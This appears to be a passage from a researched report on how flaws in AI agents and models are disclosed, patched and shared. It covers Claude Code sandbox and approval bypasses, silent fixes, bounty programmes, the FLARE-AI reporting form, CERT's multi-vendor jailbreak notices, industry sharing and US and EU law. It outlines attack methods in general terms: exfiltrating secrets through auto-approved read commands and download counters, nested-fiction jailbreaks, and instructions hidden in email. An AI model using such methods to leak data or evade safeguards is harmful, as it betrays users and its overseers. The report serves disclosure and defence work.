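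Meged's reports to Anthropic went through several rounds. He attacked Anthropic's own project with the default settings, so Anthropic could not blame a customer's configuration. Witts describes three flaws, each of which Meged found after Anthropic had patched the one before:

- In the first round, the software treated part of a command as harmless text, although it could start another program. Meged could use this to run his own code, despite 23 security checks.
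- Anthropic then removed the agent's access to the command line. Meged recovered secrets through commands that only read files, which the software approved automatically.
- In the last round, he got secrets out through public download counters on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

Meged told Help Net Security that every patch redrew the line between safe and unsafe actions, so his team knew exactly where to look next. Attackers could have studied the patches too. The patches closed the easier routes, but his attacks became harder to detect with each round. The last one needed no connection to an attacker's server and left no logs.

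Anthropic paid Meged in every round. He objects that a bounty pays for one bug, so a company can pay generously each time and still treat each bug as an isolated case. He thinks this gives everyone the impression that the problem is closed when the underlying weakness remains.

He also said that Anthropic's fixes "weren't inadequate or lazy", that each one closed the hole he had reported, and that the company was right to pay and had treated his team well.

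Meged prefers how Google handled his findings about its coding agent, Gemini CLI. He says Google called its response an "Update to the Trust Model" and so described the problem as one of design. The advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026), appeared on 24 April 2026 with the maximum severity score of 10.0.

Google made two changes to Gemini CLI. When the tool runs unattended, it no longer trusts the settings in a project folder automatically, so the owner has to declare the folder trusted. It also now enforces the owner's detailed list of permitted commands in a mode that used to ignore it.

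These changes created work for customers. Google warned that some automated jobs would not load their settings until their owners updated them, and that others might fail without notice. Narrower patches would probably have disrupted fewer jobs, so developers have a practical reason to patch one bypass at a time.

Google's approach may not have worked better than Anthropic's. The fixes in its advisory also address particular faults, and Meged does not describe a similar series of attacks on Gemini CLI after the update. His criticism of bounties is still persuasive, because three successful attacks on the same boundary are good evidence that the boundary is in the wrong place. A bounty programme could pay extra to anyone who shows that several flaws share a cause. It could also require the developer to review the whole design after a second bypass.

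Meged proposes that agent software check again whenever a later stage uses something an earlier stage approved. A command that only reads a file is no longer harmless if the next stage publishes the result. For the email assistant, this would mean checking a summary again before sending it outside the company, even if the assistant had permission to read every document it summarizes.

### Fixes without an advisory

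People who run software on their own computers need to know when to update it. The researcher Aonan Guan reported ways to steal keys through coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, which Microsoft owns. All three companies paid him; Anthropic paid $100 and GitHub paid $500. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, none of them published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, so users of older versions did not know they were at risk.

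SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that Guan also accused Anthropic of silently fixing a flaw in the part of Claude Code that blocks connections to unapproved websites. Anthropic replied that it had found and fixed the problem before receiving his report. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* dates the flaw to 20 October 2025 and the corrected version to 31 March 2026. Anthropic reportedly did not assign the flaw a CVE number or mention it in the release notes.

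Anthropic's reply addresses who found the flaw first, but customers also needed to know whether their secrets had been exposed during those five months. The change was visible in a public code repository from 27 March, but few customers read individual code changes, and attackers have more reason to read them than customers do.

Anthropic did announce the last flaw in Meged's series, as CVE-2026-54316. GitLab's copy of the advisory credits Novee and lists the affected versions, from 0.2.54 up to the fix in 2.1.163. Customers with automatic updates already had the fix, and the others could learn from the advisory that they needed to install it.

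Security teams that search only by CVE number can miss a public advisory that doesn't have one. The Gemini CLI flaw had the highest possible severity score but no CVE number when The Hacker News (2026) covered it. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* lists it under CVE-2026-12537, so it must have received one later.

The developer of a hosted product can change it for everyone at once, and customers have no version to install. EchoLeak's record is labelled "exclusively hosted service" and gives no version number. Customers still need to know when the product was vulnerable so they can look for earlier leaks. Amazon's notice about forged tool requests gave its customers a date to use in that search.

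ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's research agent, shows why customers may depend on the developer for this information. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the stolen data was sent from the service's servers. A customer monitoring its own computers and network could therefore have missed the theft. The finders reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August and acknowledged the fix in September.

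When an attack on a hosted model stops working, the finder may also be unable to tell whether the developer fixed it or an unrelated update temporarily changed the model's response. Shen and colleagues faced this uncertainty when jailbreaks lost most of their effect on GPT-3.5 in 2023.

Anthropic has been able to assign CVE numbers to flaws in its own products since 28 July 2026, as Callahan reports in Forkast. Microsoft already had this authority and used it for EchoLeak. Having the authority removes a practical obstacle to publishing advisories, but the developer still has to decide that a flaw deserves a number.

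### Three proposals for better reporting

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that the reporting of AI flaws lags far behind the reporting of software security flaws. The 34 contributors include academics, lawyers, and staff from AI developers and companies that run bounty programmes. They make three proposals.

The first is a standard flaw report, with rules of engagement for what researchers may do. The report would list the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy that the behaviour violates, along with labels to help the developer set priorities. Finders could then give every developer the same information.

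The second proposal is for developers to run disclosure programmes with a broad scope, bounties and legal protection for researchers. Longpre and Appel point out that existing bounty programmes often cover only security flaws, and want them to cover safety and trustworthiness too. They also want people who find flaws to be able to report them anonymously and stay in contact while the developer works on a fix. Many companies offer only an email address for reports.

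The third is a central office, a Disclosure Coordination Center, that would pass each report to everyone who needs to act on it. These recipients could include the model's developer, the services that host the model and the makers of applications built on it. For sensitive flaws, the office would also decide how long to wait before telling the public and handle requests for more time.

The proposals would have helped in some of the 2025 and 2026 cases. A central office could have told other vendors about EchoLeak in January 2025, although more people would then have known about an unfixed flaw. A broader scope might have made it easier to report the Codex problem, but OpenAI could still have replied that the product was working as intended.

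A standard report for each flaw does not solve the problem Meged describes, and it could encourage developers to keep treating flaws one by one. Someone would still have to compare the reports to find flaws with the same cause. A central office would be well placed to do this if it received all the reports. The 2025 paper argues for these measures without testing them, and companies that sell bounty services would benefit if developers adopted the second proposal.

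### FLARE-AI's single form

FLARE-AI, a later project by many of the same people, turns part of this plan into working software. Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing reporting systems run by AI developers, public agencies and incident databases.

| Feature | Result for the 12 systems |
|---|---|
| Accept anonymous reports | 3 |
| Allow public disclosure | 9 |
| Coordinate with other organisations | 8 |
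| Give guidance on reporting child sexual abuse material | 1 |
| Total fields in the form | From 7 (one of OpenAI's two forms) to 53 (MITRE ATLAS) |
| Required fields | From 4 (the same OpenAI form) to about 20 (CISA) |

MITRE's form is the longest, with 53 fields, but only 15 are required. The figure for coordination may overstate how much takes place. It includes systems run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but the researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

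Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted enough detail to act on. FLARE-AI is meant to suit both groups. It has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows each reporter only the questions that apply.

Suppose a researcher discovers that a hidden instruction in an email makes the company's assistant forward documents. The form would work roughly as follows:

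1. It asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Here the answers are no, yes and no. A yes to the last question would stop the normal process and bring up guidance on where to report, because even possessing such material as evidence can be illegal.
2. The researcher describes the flaw and selects the affected model. Because of the earlier answers, the form also asks about malicious use.
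3. The software finds the developer's relevant policies and suggests recipients, such as the model's developer, a public agency and a flaw database.
4. It produces a report in a format that other programs can read. The researcher can download the report without sending it to anyone.
5. If the researcher chooses to send it, the software delivers it to the selected recipients by email or directly into their systems.

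The researcher might still have to contact the company separately, since the list of recipients is mainly large developers, agencies and databases. It would also be wise to check the suggested recipients before sending anything. An incident database exists to inform the public, so it's a poor first recipient for an unfixed flaw. If the report goes to several developers, a coordinating body such as the CERT Coordination Center, which can also receive the report, would still have to get them to agree on a publication date.

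It is too early to know whether FLARE-AI works. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and the team then clarified confusing terms and added missing answer options. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether the form increases the number of reports, speeds up their assessment or improves coordination. Several organisations have promised to connect their systems to it, but they may not act on the reports any faster.

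### Legal risk to good-faith testers

A tester may have to make an assistant leak data to prove that it can, which is also what a criminal would do. Meged recovered real secrets from Anthropic's project. A researcher who did the same without permission might struggle to convince a company or a court that they meant well.

Terms of service add to the risk because they may forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", phrases a company could read broadly enough to cover ordinary testing. For example, replaying an attack 300 times to measure its success rate could look like automatic data collection. Longpre and Appel say that many researchers do not report flaws at all, partly because they lack legal protection. Anonymous reporting would reduce the risk, but only three of the 12 systems allow it.

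Copyright law can be another obstacle. Cohen and Sherrets write in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that HackerOne supports a copyright exemption for good-faith AI research. The company has also urged the US Department of Justice to extend its protections for security research to AI research. This request implies that the existing protections may not cover a researcher who tests a model for bias or dangerous advice. HackerOne runs bounty programmes for other companies, so it has a commercial interest in more testing.

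A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Longpre and Appel want this promise to apply unless there is evidence that a researcher broke the rules, so researchers would not have to prove good faith.

A safe harbour's protection depends on its wording, and one attached to a bounty programme may cover only the research that the programme accepts. If the programme accepts only security flaws, a tester who studies whether the model gives harmful advice could be unprotected. The promise also binds only the company that makes it. If a researcher attacks an email assistant that another company built on the developer's model, the developer's safe harbour doesn't stop that company from suing. Neither company can promise that a prosecutor won't bring charges.

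Testers should therefore read the current rules of every company whose system they will use, and keep a copy. The company with the email assistant can make testing safer by publishing its own rules and promise. It could also offer a test mailbox of invented documents, so researchers can demonstrate a leak without taking anyone's real data.

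## Telling everyone else: publication, shared warnings and the law

Fixing a flaw in one product doesn't inform anyone else about it. Other developers' models may have the same flaw, and thousands of companies may have connected one of those models to their own mail and files. Someone has to decide whether to tell them, how much to reveal and when.

### The case for publishing

The first argument for publishing is that the few people who discover a technique cannot write to everyone who runs an assistant and may have to defend against it. They may not even know which models are vulnerable. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* describes how Zou and colleagues, having succeeded against Meta's open model, were discussing the result when one of them decided to try ChatGPT. To their surprise, the attack worked there too.

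This premise is strongest for attacks that misuse an assistant's permissions, because a company can withdraw a permission as soon as it learns of the danger. Companies can do less about a jailbreak, and most have to wait for the developer to fix it.

The next premise is that developers fix weaknesses once they are public. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he reports that developers listen to private warnings but dispute their severity, set their own timetable for updating safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act. A finder who is free to publish has some leverage over such a developer. However, a developer in a hurry may block only the published example without fixing the underlying weakness.

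Publication also lets other people check the claim and the fix. The Hacker News could confirm the flaw in Claude for Chrome because Manifold had explained where to look, and researchers still use Zou and colleagues' method as a standard test. Such checks require details that attackers also want.

The argument also depends on enough defenders acting on the news before attackers do. A bank's security team may read a technical account the day it appears, but a small firm that bought its assistant from a vendor may never hear of it.

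### The case for holding back

In ordinary software, a delay before publication gives the vendor time to write a patch. Prompt injection may never have a complete fix, so publishing a technique may be just as dangerous after the delay as before it. That is a reason for caution, but it also weakens the case for waiting, because companies remain unaware of a risk they could reduce themselves by limiting what their assistants can do.

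Jailbreaks are also easy to copy. Exploiting a software flaw often takes a skilled programmer, even with a good description of the flaw, but anyone can paste a jailbreak into a chat window. Developers can easily block a known text, as OpenAI apparently did in 2023, but many of those jailbreaks worked again once typos were added.

The hardest problem is that one technique may work on many models, whose developers will not all have a fix ready at the same time. Waiting for the slowest developer leaves other developers' customers without a warning for longer, but publishing sooner exposes the slowest developer's customers. Some copies of open models will never be fixed, because people have downloaded them and run them on their own computers.

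MITRE's ATLAS lists searching published research as a technique attackers use, under the name Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis (AML.T0001). An attacker who has chosen a target looks for papers on the weaknesses of that kind of model and for existing code that exploits them. MITRE grades the technique Demonstrated, one step below the grade for techniques used in a real incident. The grade doesn't measure how much time the research saves an attacker, which matters more when deciding whether to publish.

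The two arguments mostly concern different information, so they conflict less than they appear to. Defenders need to know how an attack reaches a system, which permissions it exploits and what would contain it, while attackers gain most from finished text or working code. The arguments do conflict for people who want to test a fix, because they need the text or code too.

### Whether publication speeds up attacks or fixes

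There is little evidence on either point. To measure the effect of publication, researchers would need to know when finders published each technique, when attackers first used it and when developers fixed the weakness behind it. They would also need to compare these with similar techniques that finders had not made public. Individual cases can only suggest what that comparison might show.

The malicious calendar invitation is the best candidate for an attack that disclosure sped up. A criminal tool for generating these invitations appeared within six months of Miggo's disclosure, though nobody knows whether the seller copied Miggo. But documented criminal use of indirect injection as a whole came nearly three years after the first paper on it, so publication was evidently not enough to make criminals adopt the method.

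Some of the most suggestive evidence that publicity leads to fixes comes from people who wanted their jailbreaks to keep working. The Discord users who kept their prompts off public websites clearly believed it did, and they had reason to pay attention, but they could have been wrong. EchoLeak can't show whether publication leads to fixes, because Microsoft finished its fix before anyone published. The prospect of publication may have made Microsoft work faster, but the fix was still slow.

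Outside scrutiny seems to affect what companies admit. According to the broadcaster CNA, AI developers often disclosed their agents' break-outs in 2026 weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. It is unclear whether this scrutiny also leads to better fixes.

So neither side can settle the matter with data. A finder would do better to ask how much skill it takes to copy the attack and whether readers can do anything to protect themselves.

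### Delay, partial description and vetted access

Finders can also choose something between full publication and silence. The CERT Coordination Center, a US organisation at Carnegie Mellon University that helps finders and vendors coordinate, did this for a pair of jailbreaks that worked on many companies' models. It told most of the developers first, then published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* 50 days later, on 25 April 2025.

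The delay gave those developers time to respond before the public knew. It was a compromise, because users had no warning for seven weeks and the length of the delay did not depend on whether every developer had finished responding.

The notice also describes the class of attack without reproducing the prompts. In the jailbreak called "Inception", the user asks the model to imagine a fictional scenario, then a second one inside it, where the model behaves as though it had no safety rules. In the other, the user asks how the model should not reply to something, then alternates between ordinary and forbidden questions. Three months earlier, CERT Coordination Center's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) had described, in similarly general terms, a jailbreak built on questions about a period of history.

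Leaving out the text helps only if the text is hard to recreate. An experienced hobbyist could probably write a version of Inception from that description in an afternoon. Leaving out the strings that Zou and colleagues computed would be far more effective, since a reader who knows only the method still needs computing power and expertise. Partial description also makes testing harder for defenders, who have to write their own version first and cannot be sure that it matches the original.

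The third option is to share the full material with a vetted group. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading AI developers support, does this among its members. Its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks. The Forum also hopes to give a wider group tools and resources that it considers too sensitive to publish.

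The best-known schemes for vetting individual researchers and security staff, rather than companies, control access to powerful models, not to libraries of attacks on models. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) describes Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which let trusted security practitioners use models with advanced hacking abilities for defence. A similar procedure could work for attack texts, with an application, a check of the applicant's identity and purpose, and a promise not to share the texts.

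Vetting keeps the material useful for testing, unlike partial description, but it gives whoever runs the scheme a great deal of power. A developer that vets its own critics has a reason to prefer friendly ones, and an independent researcher or small company may not qualify. The larger the group, the more likely someone is to leak the text. Sharing a fingerprint of a prompt, as BinaryShield does, avoids part of that risk, but nobody can replay an attack from a fingerprint.

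### How one flaw reaches several developers

Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on every model can contact each developer, but this is slow and sometimes impossible. Gleave reports that, among developers of leading models, only OpenAI and Anthropic have any concrete way to report jailbreaks. The finder can instead give the report to a coordinator.

The CERT Coordination Center accepted that role for the two jailbreaks of 2025, one from David Kuzsmar and the other from Jacob Liddle. According to its notice, Inception worked on eight companies' products and the other jailbreak on seven, with almost the same prompt wording each time. The Center recorded when it told each developer and what it heard back.

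| Developer | Told | Days before publication | Statement received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March 2025 | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March 2025 | 50 | 27 March |
| Meta | 18 March 2025 | 38 | None |
| X | 8 April 2025 | 17 | None |

Microsoft's Copilot is among the products, but Microsoft has no entry of its own. The notice does not explain why Meta and X heard later than the rest.

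DeepSeek replied that the problem was a traditional jailbreak, not a vulnerability in the system's architecture. The Center's record lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by Inception, although the description in the same record names DeepSeek among the affected companies. According to the notice, various vendors provided statements and altered their services, but it includes only DeepSeek's statement. Developers may have made changes without formally saying so. A customer could not tell from the record alone which products were safe by the end of April.

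The case shows that a central office can get one warning to competitors on three continents, but also that its influence is limited when it can't compel anyone to answer. FLARE-AI's form makes it easier for a finder to send the Center a report, but doesn't help with the steps that follow.

Developers can also warn each other. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks specific to the most advanced AI. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names the six companies that have taken part so far: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may share three kinds of information:

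- flaws, such as jailbreaks and poisoned data
- threats, such as the people trying to steal or manipulate a model, and the indicators that reveal them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biological weapons or hacking

A company that receives such information may use it only for safety and security. The agreement lists nine permitted uses, including detecting attacks, training a model to close known gaps and planning for incidents. The restriction matters because the members are competitors, and a company would hesitate to describe its model's worst weakness if a rival could use the description commercially.

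The Forum reports that sharing has led to concrete improvements at member companies. It does not say how many flaws members have shared or how long fixes took after a warning, and it gives no example of a flaw that one company fixed because another had warned it. Some secrecy is unavoidable because a public list of shared jailbreaks would help attackers, but totals and average times would not. Until the Forum publishes such figures, outsiders know that members use the channel to share jailbreaks but must rely on the members' own claims that it works.

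Membership is another limit. Five of the eight companies whose products Inception affected belong to the Forum, but DeepSeek, Mistral and X do not. A warning sent only through the Forum would have missed those three and every company that builds products on the members' models. The Forum plans to try sharing with other developers of advanced AI first, so the company with the email assistant would still depend on its supplier to pass on a warning.

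Companies also need to agree on what deserves an urgent warning. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Forum proposed a rating system for jailbreaks, modelled on the severity scores that security teams use for software. The ratings would depend on how much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. Anthropic has also published an early draft of a severity framework, developed with its Glasswing partners. A common scale would have been useful for Inception, which the CERT Coordination Center considered low in severity on its own but more worrying because it worked on so many systems. A common scale would not end disputes, as the two different scores for EchoLeak show.

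A broader exchange is still a proposal. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes plans that an alliance of more than 120 organisations published in August 2026. Members would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, notify anyone affected and analyse the causes together. The exchange could then publish tests and detection rules for everyone. Reports of near misses are the most promising for early warning, because a company that stops an attack usually has no reason to tell anyone. The draft also calls for independent governance, so that no vendor can control the findings.

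### The US information-sharing law

Lawyers can stop a company from sharing a warning even if its engineers want to. Competitors who exchange information may worry about antitrust law, and an attack prompt copied from a customer's mailbox may contain personal data. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks in the United States. (It has the same initials as the cybersecurity agency CISA, and news reports use "CISA" for both.)

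Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) summarises the protections for companies that share "cyber threat indicators" or "defensive measures" under the Act. These companies are exempt from certain kinds of liability, including under antitrust law, and keep their trade secret protection and legal privilege. The public cannot obtain the shared material through freedom-of-information requests, and federal agencies may use it only for cybersecurity purposes.

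Congress gave the Act a ten-year life and has since let it lapse twice.

| Period | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during the government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under a short extension |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force again |
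| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under another short extension |

The February law applied retroactively from the original expiry date (Brown, 2026, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). Companies that kept sharing during the gaps therefore regained their protection, but they could not have counted on that at the time.

At the start of December 2026 the Act is in force but due to expire on 11 December. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) still gave that date on 23 November. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a legal definition of AI. A Senate vote to begin debate on the bill failed in July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*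 (2026) calls the bill's future uncertain after the November elections. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held up a long renewal because he wants it to address free speech.

Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the law's lapse in autumn 2025 seems to have had little effect on sharing. Companies may have expected Congress to restore the law quickly, and a longer gap could discourage sharing more. Industry groups describe each expiry as a serious danger.

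How far the Act covers flaws in AI models is less clear. Details of a hidden instruction that makes an assistant leak email look much like an ordinary cyber threat indicator. A jailbreak that makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon fits less easily, because nobody has broken into a computer or stolen any data. In June 2026 Meserole, the Forum's executive director, asked Congress for clear guidance on which security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law. He also asked when the public could obtain information that a company voluntarily gives the government.

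### Gold Eagle and the two kinds of AI vulnerability

In 2026 the US government created a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, it handles software vulnerabilities that AI has discovered. People could easily mistake it for a place to report jailbreaks, which it is not. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it with AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure. It checks reports, removes duplicates, decides which flaws are most urgent and helps distribute patches.

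Gold Eagle suits reports of flaws that AI tools find in other software, such as a programming error in a hospital's database, but it was not designed for flaws in AI systems themselves, such as a chatbot obeying instructions hidden in a web page.

Some cases could fit both descriptions. For example, Claude for Chrome accepted faked clicks because of an ordinary programming mistake in an AI product. If an AI tool had found that mistake, Gold Eagle might reasonably have taken the report. A model's general tendency to follow planted instructions would still be a poor fit for Gold Eagle, because there would be no patch to distribute.

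The two systems are connected through VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon. Gold Eagle discloses vulnerabilities through it, CISA uses it for ordinary coordinated disclosure, and the CERT Coordination Center's notice on Inception is available in its data format. CISA tells people with traditional reports to keep using VINCE directly. Gold Eagle also depends on the 2015 Act. Industry associations quoted by Federal News Network called the programme "fundamentally at risk" without the Act's protections, although they were lobbying for the Act's renewal at the time.

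### The November 2026 talks and the NIST workshop

On 12 November 2026, members of President Trump's AI task force discussed how to get critical sectors, such as banking and energy, to report cyberattacks that use AI. They also considered how infrastructure operators could disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. Emil Michael, the vice chair, described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. CNA's account relies on an administration spokesperson, who did not announce a rule.

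Such standards could make late disclosures like those of 2026 less common, but they will be harder to put into practice without the agencies that already receive reports. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that CISA had been absent from public discussions about the group, and that experts thought it could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result. CISA sponsors the CERT Coordination Center's notices and helps to run Gold Eagle.

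In November, NIST published a report on its 14 May workshop about AI incidents, which had more than 400 participants. According to the news site ExecutiveGov's summary of the findings, ordinary security monitoring may miss a prompt injection, isolating one computer may not stop an agent with access to several other services, and investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident.

Workshop participants made nonbinding recommendations for common report formats, better preservation of evidence and coordinated channels for sharing information. NIST plans to update its guide to incident response for AI, and may also revise SP 800-150, the 2016 guide by Johnson, Badger and colleagues that defines threat intelligence. NIST's *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides from the workshop, separates attacks on AI systems from harm caused by misuse or malfunction, and proposes different work on each.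 That distinction would help people decide whether to send a jailbreak report to a security team or a safety team.

The participants wanted contracts to require vendors to notify customers of incidents and preserve evidence, a recommendation that companies can act on without any new guidance. The company with the email assistant could ask for such a clause when it renews its contract with the model's developer. It could also ask the developer to pass on warnings about flaws that affect the model, which would partly make up for the company's exclusion from the Frontier Model Forum.

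### Duties to report incidents in the US and the EU

Sharing a warning differs from reporting an incident. The Forum's brief describes sharing as continuous, voluntary and mutual. Reporting usually follows a particular event, goes in one direction to an authority, and may be a legal duty. The Forum warns that companies will share less if joining a sharing scheme exposes them to reporting requirements. This is plausible, but the Forum's members are the companies that strict reporting rules would burden most.

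The United States is close to adopting a general duty for critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) describes a rule under a 2022 law that would require companies in 16 sectors, apart from most small businesses, to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The rule was under White House review on 1 October 2026 and will probably take effect in early 2027. If a hidden instruction caused a covered company's AI assistant to leak a large amount of confidential data, the company might have to report it, since the rule does not depend on whether the attacker targeted a model or an ordinary server.

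Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Developers who sign the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act must make a first report within two days if a model is involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days if it is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

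Under the Cyber Resilience Act as adopted in 2024, makers of software and connected devices must, from 11 September 2026, warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and provide more detail within 72 hours. An email assistant sold as part of an office program could come under this law, but a purely hosted service may not.

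All of these duties apply only after attackers have used a flaw or something has gone seriously wrong. Two researchers getting Inception to work would not have triggered them, and neither would the 2023 paper on indirect injection. At that stage, the law leaves the people who know about a technique to decide whether to publish it, tell a coordinator, share it with a closed group or keep quiet.
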